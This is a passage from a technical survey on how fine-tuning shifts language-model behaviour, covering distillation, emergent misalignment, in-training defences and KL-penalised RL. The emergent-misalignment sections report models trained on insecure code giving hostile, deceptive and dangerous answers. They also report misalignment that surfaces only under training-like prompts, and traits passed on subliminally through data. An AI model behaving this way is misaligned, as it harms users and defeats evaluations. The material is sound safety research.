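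Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained Llama 3.2 1B students on science, medicine and arithmetic, with Llama 3.1 8B teachers specialised in each task. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's. At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5×10⁻⁵, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the answers.

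Piskorz and colleagues found that distillation with forward KL at the lower learning rate gave strong accuracy with little forgetting, which seriously challenges the claim that on-policy data prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues had found that SFT at a lower learning rate forgot less but never reached the same accuracy, even with more passes over the data. The results may differ because a distilled student learns from the teacher's full distribution at each token, whereas SFT provides only the one token in the demonstration. Piskorz and colleagues used small students, mostly short answers, and teachers from each student's own model family, so their result may not hold for long demonstrations from an unfamiliar model.

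On-policy answers did help in other ways. Students trained on them scored 10 to 15% higher on a harder version of the arithmetic task. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, almost every student switched to Spanish, except those trained on their own answers with reverse KL. Given a student's English answer, the teacher is still likely to continue in English, and reverse KL lets the student keep using English.

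Reverse KL was harder to train with. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in all settings with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. As in SFT, the forward-KL gradient on each logit is a difference between two probabilities, so its size cannot exceed 1. Reverse KL contains the logarithm of their ratio, which can become arbitrarily large if the student often produces a token that has almost no probability under the teacher.

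However, *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the direction of KL affected forgetting in multi-step agentic tasks. Across two student sizes and two general benchmarks, a forward-KL version lowered all four scores by 1.4 to 5.6 points, while the reverse-KL version raised them all.

The method also relies on the teacher's probabilities being useful for whatever the student writes. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes how this fails when a partial answer has already gone wrong. The teacher's probabilities then mix several possible continuations, and in a repetition loop the teacher may predict more repetition, leaving the student no signal to escape it.

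### When the model is its own teacher

A model can also act as its own teacher if it has extra information, such as a correct solution in its prompt. The student is the same model, but it is given only the question and learns to match the teacher. This method trains on answers the student generates, unlike the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect known facts.

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method, SDPO, with GRPO on models trained on math, science, tool use and coding in sequence. The math stage raised the score on AIME competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4% with SDPO and to 44.7% with GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model's AIME score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. The GRPO model finished above the starting model in every category. When the teacher's weights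 moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each update, SDPO's scores collapsed during the third task and stayed near zero.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the density of the feedback. SDPO trains on a target at every token, so it reinforces the teacher's formatting habits and errors many times in each answer. Using only on-policy answers was evidently not enough to prevent forgetting in these runs.

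Self-distillation can reduce variety even when accuracy improves. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied the version in which the teacher sees one sampled correct answer. They show that the best policy under this objective favours answers that resemble the samples. If π₀ is the starting model, d a sampled demonstration, and β the weight of an optional KL penalty toward π₀, the best policy is

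π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp( (1/(1+β)) E_d[ ln( π₀(y|x,d) / π₀(y|x) ) ] )

The logarithm measures how much more probable an answer becomes once the model has seen the demonstration. In the opening example, suppose the model gives the common answer a probability of 0.95 after seeing the common answer and 0.8 after seeing the rare one. The odds for the common answer are then 19 to 1 and 4 to 1. If 90% of the samples are the common answer and β is 0, the best policy has odds of 19^0.9 × 4^0.1, or about 16 to 1. The starting model's odds were 9 to 1, and an ideal RL policy with equal rewards for both answers would keep them there. If the teacher copies the student during training, the next round starts from the narrower distribution.

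Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the same narrowing when they trained Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct on four sets of science questions. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

| Model and method | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
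| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation improved the typical answer, but self-distilled models gained less from repeated attempts. Materials science was an exception, where self-distilled Olmo also had the higher pass@16. In another task, path-finding, the researchers gave the teacher more varied demonstrations from other models, but the student's answers were still narrow. These results cover correct answers used as demonstrations. Feedback such as a program's error message may have a different effect because it refers to the answer the student wrote.

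### Where to measure the drift

Later results only partly support the idea that KL on the new task determines forgetting, which would let developers compare all these methods by a single number. *GFT* (2026) reports the expected pattern for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, where SFT produced the largest KL and the most forgetting and GRPO produced little of either. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had lower KL and less forgetting than SFT, but KL did not reliably predict which of the two kinds of SFT would cause more forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU, Self-SFT moved it less than SFT (39.3 nats compared with 48.4) but made it forget more.

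*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each comparison includes only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model had a larger KL than an SFT model but kept its old skills better. A model can evidently change its answers to new prompts a great deal and still keep most of the computation behind its old skills.

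In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor by measuring drift on old tasks as well as new ones. They trained five Qwen base models on math and measured drift as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between next-token predictions before and after training. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B show how much the two kinds of drift can differ. Accuracy changes are in points and drift is in hundredths of a nat.

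| Training method | Math accuracy | Other accuracy | Drift on math | Drift on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.8 | −4.5 | 7.70 | 2.63 |
| RLVR | +6.5 | +0.2 | 4.06 | 0.34 |
| Distillation from Qwen3 8B Base | −1.9 | −2.7 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Distillation from its own SFT version | +2.2 | −2.7 | 7.08 | 1.94 |
| Distillation from its own RLVR version | +6.2 | −0.2 | 4.22 | 0.47 |

Distillation from Qwen3 8B Base changed the student's predictions on math far less than RLVR did, but changed its predictions on other tasks about three times as much and caused more forgetting. Drift on other tasks was associated with forgetting in every model, and more consistently than drift on math was.

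All three distilled students in the table learned from their own answers, so the differences between them come from the teacher. The teacher trained by SFT passed on part of its forgetting, while the one trained by RLVR passed on its gains with almost no forgetting. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger base model passes on general preferences from pretraining, which affect predictions far beyond math. In a controlled comparison, training the larger teacher on math first, by either SFT or RLVR, concentrated the student's changes more on math.

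A mathematical guarantee also needs the old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

B √( H D / 2 )

where B bounds the reward, H is the length of the answer in tokens, and D is the mean KL per token on that task. For a reward between 0 and 1, this is the same limit that SAFE-DRIFT's budget places on undesirable answers, and it loosens quickly with length. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token answer adds up to 0.5 nats, and reward could fall by as much as 0.5.

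Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model could already do. Low KL on that task doesn't guarantee that old behaviour is preserved, since a model can keep its answers to the new prompts and still change its answers to others. In practice, a developer has to measure drift on a sample of the prompts where behaviour should stay the same, and any ability missing from that sample goes unchecked.

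## Narrow demonstrations that change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning on one kind of task can change a model's answers to unrelated prompts. The side effects described so far were mostly lost facts and skills, but demonstrations can also change the values a model appears to have. In the best-known case, a few thousand coding examples led a model to give hostile or dangerous answers to everyday questions. In this section, drift means the change from the starting model to the fine-tuned model, and the KL penalties use the starting model as their reference. Developers have usually already trained this starting model to be helpful and safe.

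### Insecure code and everyday questions

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data.

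The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the effect appears, because nobody chose those 48 questions for their results.

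Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that each user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone does not explain the effect. The same answer can teach a model different things depending on the request.

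Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the gradients from the two sets of identical insecure answers. After centring on the mean, gradients tended to be similar within a set and unrelated or opposed between sets. Centring may exaggerate this contrast. If the mean covers two equally large sets, subtracting it leaves their averages pointing in exactly opposite directions. The comparison shows that the two sets give the model different training signals, but it doesn't show that one signal reverses the other.

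Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four large models. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight selected questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
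| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, by 11 and 5 points. Part of the drop after training on insecure code may therefore come from fine-tuning on code in general.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on the insecure demonstrations often changes more than how it writes code, although that change alone could fit the demonstrations. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution (as summarised by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*). Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty to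 the training loss. When they trained the model a little further without the penalty, the misalignment spread to other topics.

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the shift in behaviour on a prompt is the dot product of the weight change and a vector that describes the prompt. Coding prompts have the vector (2, 1), where the 2 represents what all prompts share and the 1 represents what is specific to code. Other prompts have the vector (2, 0). If the demonstrations require a shift of 5 on coding prompts, the smallest weight change that produces it is (2, 1), with a length of about 2.2. This change also shifts behaviour on other prompts by 4. A weight change of (0, 5) would produce the same shift on coding prompts and none on other prompts, but it is more than twice as long.

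Penalizing changes to the answers on other prompts can keep the weights near (0, 5). Without the penalty, each further step on coding examples moves the weights along (2, 1), and other prompts shift four-fifths as much as coding prompts. The same kind of overlap explained why invented facts about name-like places disturbed a model's memory of real facts.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found similar overlap inside 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal representations of training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more similar when the test prompt's representation had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this initial overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random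 directions. In the last layer, the initial overlap accounted for only 26%.

The starting model also influences which questions get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used the model's representations of the questions before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. They also found that the misaligned models' scores on individual questions correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 on average, with those of the pretrained model, which had no safety training.

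That weak correlation is relevant to Giordani's explanation that training on insecure code erodes earlier alignment training and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. In Giordani's main example, the pretrained and misaligned models assigned similar probabilities to a violent answer, and the instruct model assigned it a much lower one. Erosion may be part of the cause, but erosion alone can't easily explain the control with legitimate requests, where training on the same insecure answers left behaviour on the standard questions intact.

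Costa and Vicente propose that training also damages the model's ability to represent different characters. They had models play 100 personas and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. MMLU accuracy did not drop detectably for any of the four models, so a general loss of ability does not explain the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

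### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned two versions of each of 12 open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code. The models had 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each version completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the one trained on secure code. This comparison separates the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning on code.

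Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run, and seven in neither. Larger models were more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap in scores, but most of that correlation comes from the few models above 200 billion parameters.

In many cases the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved several checkpoints during each run and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. Across the seven affected runs, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by that checkpoint, and at least 90% in five of the seven. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment scores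 fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56.

These results may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the safe checkpoints with hindsight, and a difference too small to be statistically significant can still be real. Early stopping was also much less effective when the training topic was close to the behaviour being tested. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models scored worse on the alignment test, and no checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance.

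Changing the training settings seems less promising in Zhang and colleagues' results. They varied the learning-rate schedule for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice and found that runs with lower training loss mostly had lower alignment scores. When they used more than 200 test questions, no run scored more than about 5 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run with higher loss. Early stopping could still help, since a model can come close to its best performance on a task while its training loss is still falling.

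Training data need not be deliberately harmful to cause misalignment either. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Heavily downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

Measured rates of misalignment also depend on how researchers score and format the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the rates change substantially when researchers use different judges or thresholds to score the same outputs. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but most of this apparent recovery came from differences in response length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

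### Five defences during fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need a defence that works during training. Kaczér and colleagues compared five:

- A KL penalty discourages divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning examples themselves.
- A feature-space penalty called LDIFS does the same with the squared distance between the two models' internal activations.
- Preventive steering adds a "persona vector" to the activations during training. This vector is the average difference between the model's activations when told to be evil and when told to be helpful. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to build it into the weights. Developers leave the vector out when they use the model.
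- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, and leaves it out afterwards. The instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so they should cause smaller updates.
- Interleaving mixes harmless instruction-following examples into the training data.

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They judged each defence by whether it prevented broad misalignment, kept answers coherent, let the model learn harmless tasks, and still let it learn the narrow behaviour in the demonstrations. The last criterion matters for uses such as generating realistic bad medical advice to test medical students, an example from Schreiber and Goldstein.

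The table shows results averaged over the four harmful datasets. The last column gives the average accuracy on three altered versions of OpSwap, a harmless arithmetic task in which symbols such as + and × exchange meanings.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain | Accuracy on altered arithmetic |
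|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

The LDIFS penalty had almost no effect. Results barely changed when the researchers varied its weight a hundredfold, so it may have been too weak to constrain training.

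Persona vectors prevented broad misalignment best but also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. In a separate RL experiment on GSM8K math problems, GRPO without any defence raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the persona vector at the strength used in the main tests, accuracy fell to 38%. In RL the model writes the answers it learns from, so the added vector may have made those answers worse. A KL penalty lowered accuracy by only 3 points, while interleaving and inoculation prompting did not hurt it.

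Inoculation prompting worked better on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, where it cut general misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5% and also suppressed more of the narrow behaviour. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

### What the KL penalty blocks

Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty applies to the same tokens that the demonstrations are meant to change, so a stronger penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. On medical advice, a weight of 0.03 left 10.3% of general answers misaligned. A weight of 0.3 removed the broad effect but also suppressed the narrow behaviour the demonstrations taught, cutting misaligned answers within medicine from 51.7% to 6.6%. The trade-off was smaller on insecure code, where a weight of 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and kept nearly all of the narrow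 behaviour.

On the altered arithmetic task, the model trained with a KL penalty did no better than before fine-tuning. It had already learned from a very large amount of text that + means addition, and the penalty discouraged it from giving up that confident prediction. On ordinary arithmetic, it scored 48%, higher than the model trained with ordinary SFT.

The strength of the penalty does not fully explain this failure. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of only 0.0001. With a KL weight of 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of about 0.9, for either direction of KL. A model that fully minimised the loss would therefore still learn the task. The software's scaling of the penalty or the short training run may also have contributed.

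The KL penalty did not stop the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it. The answers in this test are passages from the supplied text, so the model may have needed mainly to learn which words to copy rather than to reverse a rule it already knew. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often a KL penalty would stop a model from learning ordinary customers' tasks.

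### Choosing the harmless examples

Interleaving leaves the loss on the customer's examples unchanged and adds other examples on which broad misalignment would raise the loss. In the two-weight model, this is like adding prompts with the vector (2, 0) and training for no shift on them.

Some harmless examples help much more than others. An answer that aligned and misaligned models predict equally well gives training little reason to prefer one over the other. Kaczér and colleagues therefore scored each candidate by how much worse misaligned models predict it:

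s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, L_mis is the average for several misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps answers with very low loss from dominating. If the losses are 0.8 and 1.2 nats and ε is negligible, the score is 0.5. The rule is based on the gap in perplexity between the two kinds of model. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset under test, so the selection did not require knowing the customer's data in advance.

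Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model's general answers less coherent. The researchers removed them and added the highest-scoring remaining examples, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut general misalignment to 1.0%, kept the narrow behaviour, and produced fewer incoherent answers than random interleaving.

Selection helped less in the 32-billion-parameter model. With 5% added data, 4.5% of general answers were misaligned when the examples were selected and 5.2% when they were random. Raising the share to 50% lowered these rates to 0.3% and 1.0%. A third version used random prompts with answers written by the original model. At 5%, it was about as effective as random interleaving, but only 1.8% of general answers were incoherent, compared with 7.4% for random interleaving. Again, answers that the model was already likely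 to give seem to cause fewer side effects.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Standard test questions may miss misalignment that appears mainly in contexts resembling the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the same questions came in a format that resembled the training data, the rate was 25.0%. With that format, it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

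Further training on harmless data worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time in the training-like format and almost never otherwise. The original control, which used legitimate requests for insecure code, also caused more misalignment than it had seemed to. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled its training prompts, though GPT-4o stayed close to zero.

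Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method on the insecure-code data. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it lowered misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction used in training, and in some cases harmless instructions with a similar form, could bring the misalignment back.

Training on the model's own answers reduced this effect but did not remove it. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Training on the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3 32B.

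Interleaving raises the same concern, since Kaczér and colleagues measured broad misalignment mainly on the standard questions. A provider that mixes harmless data into a customer's examples would also need to test the model in contexts that resemble those examples.

### KL penalties on ordinary tasks

Harmless demonstrations also change behaviour outside their own task. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small instruct models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. SFT moved the scores up or down by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while RLVR moved them by 1.5. About half of the changes under SFT were improvements.

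For two of the models, the researchers added a KL penalty to SFT at several weights. The average change fell from 4.7 points with no penalty to 4.3 at a weight of 0.05, 3.8 at 0.1 and 2.3 at 0.5. The penalty reduced improvements as well as harm because it pulls the model toward its starting behaviour, whether good or bad. It is therefore most useful when the developer trusts the starting model.

Elcock and colleagues doubt that early stopping would fully prevent this kind of drift, because in their runs much of it had appeared by the time the model learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein's result is more favourable, but it covers only the extra harm from insecure code, after subtracting the effect of training on secure code, so the two studies measure different changes.

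### Subliminal learning and a decaying penalty

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's demonstrations even though they seem unrelated to that trait. Researchers have shown this reliably only when teacher and student start from the same model. Filtering the demonstrations by content cannot be relied on to prevent the transfer, so limiting the student's drift is an attractive alternative.

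*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit with harmless traits. Teacher models that preferred a particular animal wrote solutions to math problems, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal. They trained student models on the rest with a forward-KL penalty like the one Kaplan and colleagues used to protect known facts, but with the untrained student as the reference. The penalty's weight stays at 1 during the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero. They call this method liminal training.

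Across five models, ordinary SFT raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 percentage points, while liminal training, which adds a KL penalty, raised it by 0.9. The average gains in GSM8K accuracy were similar, at 23.0 points with ordinary SFT and 22.2 with liminal training. For Llama 3 8B, though, the GSM8K gain was 7.3 points smaller with the penalty.

The researchers then compared schedules using a more visible trait. A teacher from another model family solved math problems in French, and the researchers measured how often the student then answered English questions in French. The French rates below are averages over all of training.

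| KL schedule | Answers in French | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then decay | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the KL penalty early in training kept the rate of French answers close to its starting value of 5.5% and preserved most of the math gain. The French rate is averaged over training, which makes the late schedule look worse because its average includes French answers given before the penalty began. This averaging does not explain the late schedule's low math score, which suggests that a penalty near the end of training undoes some useful learning.

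The trait did not return as the penalty faded in these runs, whereas Soligo and colleagues saw misalignment spread after brief training without a penalty. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably produce subliminal misalignment in their models, so we don't know whether a decaying penalty would prevent it.

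## How the KL penalty ties the later policy to the supervised model

The KL penalty used after supervised fine-tuning usually takes the supervised model as its reference, so it carries the effects of the demonstrations into the later policy. A short derivation shows how. In this section, drift means the change from the reference policy to the later policy.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

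For a prompt x, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty seeks the policy π that maximises the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the maximum, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. If we put this expression for the reward back into the objective, the reference policy cancels:

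J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and adds that if a network cannot represent π* exactly, its best policy is the one closest to π* in reverse KL. Penalised RL therefore trains the policy to match a reweighted copy of the reference.

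For any two answers a and b, Z drops out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [ π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ] × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

If answer a is one-tenth as probable as answer b under the reference, it needs a reward advantage of β ln 10, or about 2.3β, to become equally probable. An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but training will almost never sample an answer with a probability of one in a billion and so cannot reinforce it.

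### Three answers and two references

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the supervised model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With β at 1, the weights are 0.70, 0.25e ≈ 0.68 and 0.05e³ ≈ 1.00. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.38, gives the optimal probabilities in the second row of the table.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 3 | KL from its reference |
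|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.68 nats |
| Optimum, β = 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 nats |
| Second reference | 0.745 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.22 nats |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.90 nats |

The second reference represents a model trained on demonstrations that rarely showed the best answer. With the same rewards and β, that answer ends with a probability of 0.07 instead of 0.42. The drift is also smaller, 0.22 nats instead of 0.68, so a low KL in this stage can mean that the policy never reached the best answers. Halving β raises the best answer's probability to 0.44, but it also raises the KL to nearly three times the original. A lower β also weakens the penalty on every answer the reward model overrates.

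The effect of the coefficient β depends on the scale of the rewards. In InstructGPT, a one-point lead in reward means that contractors would choose the higher-scoring of two answers about 73% of the time. With its β of 0.02, that lead multiplies the answer's odds over the other by e^50 at the optimum, compared with the reference model. The reference model's probabilities for whole answers can differ by factors as large, so it still matters, but training usually stops long before the policy reaches that optimum.

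When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of being correct by e^(1/β). Dymetman shows that a developer can therefore choose a target accuracy and work out β from it. Going from 10% to 90% correct requires a β of about 0.23, and going from 50% to 90% requires about 0.46. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers.

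Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with coefficient β, each run to its optimum, produce the same policy as one round with coefficient β/k. Starting from the first reference, four rounds at β = 4 would therefore end at the same 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. In the paper's experiments, the two approaches reached similar scores from the reward model, but resetting the reference gave a significantly higher true reward. The formula describes only the end point, so the difference must come from the training path.

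### The penalty in a training run

The log-ratio of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t ln( π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) )

At each token, the program compares the probabilities under the policy and the frozen reference. In the PPO pipeline behind InstructGPT, it subtracts β times the log of their ratio from that token's reward and adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer. The RL algorithm then treats the penalty like any other reward. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as leaving the reward unchanged and putting an estimate of the KL directly into the loss. In principle, both methods optimize the same objective.

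Developers can fix β in advance or adjust it during training. Ziegler and colleagues did the latter for some runs, using a controller that aims for a chosen KL:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )
β_new = β (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 12, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At 15 nats β still rises by only 2%, because the clip limits each correction. An adaptive coefficient makes runs with differently scaled rewards easier to compare, because each run ends near a known distance from the supervised model. But if the policy is below the target, the controller lowers β until the policy drifts further, whether or not more drift would help.

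### Estimating the divergence from samples

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, defined the three estimators that programs commonly apply to the policy's sampled answers. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −ln w
k2 = ½ (ln w)²
k3 = w − 1 − ln w

The first, k1, is the plain log-ratio. Its average is exactly the reverse KL, but single values are often negative, which makes it noisy. The second is never negative, but its average is only approximately the KL. The third adds w − 1 to k1, which usually offsets some of the noise and leaves the average unchanged, because w averages 1 over the policy's own answers. The three estimators give the following values for the first optimum in the example, where the true KL is 0.68.

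| Estimator | Values for the three answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.87, 0.13, 2.13 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| k2 | 0.38, 0.01, 2.27 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| k3 | 0.52, 0.01, 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was only 0.2%. At a true KL of 0.5, the bias of k2 was 25%, and k3 was only slightly less noisy than k1. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

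That conclusion does not hold for every pair of distributions. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that k3 is not guaranteed to have lower variance than k1, and that its variance can be unbounded. They measured a GPT-2 model that DPO had trained to write positive film reviews. Single-sample estimates gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16 for k1, and 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54 for k3. k3 did worse because of rare negative reviews, to which the reference model assigned much higher probability than the trained model did. For such a review, w is enormous and the calculation also becomes numerically unstable, which explains why k3 missed the true value even though it is unbiased in theory.

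The model already produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, so Amini and colleagues propose calculating the exact KL between the two next-token distributions instead of looking only at the sampled token. This cut the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.11. They then trained 18 models with this estimator and 18 with k1, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best reward for their KL, 76% were trained with the exact calculation.

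### When the gradient is wrong

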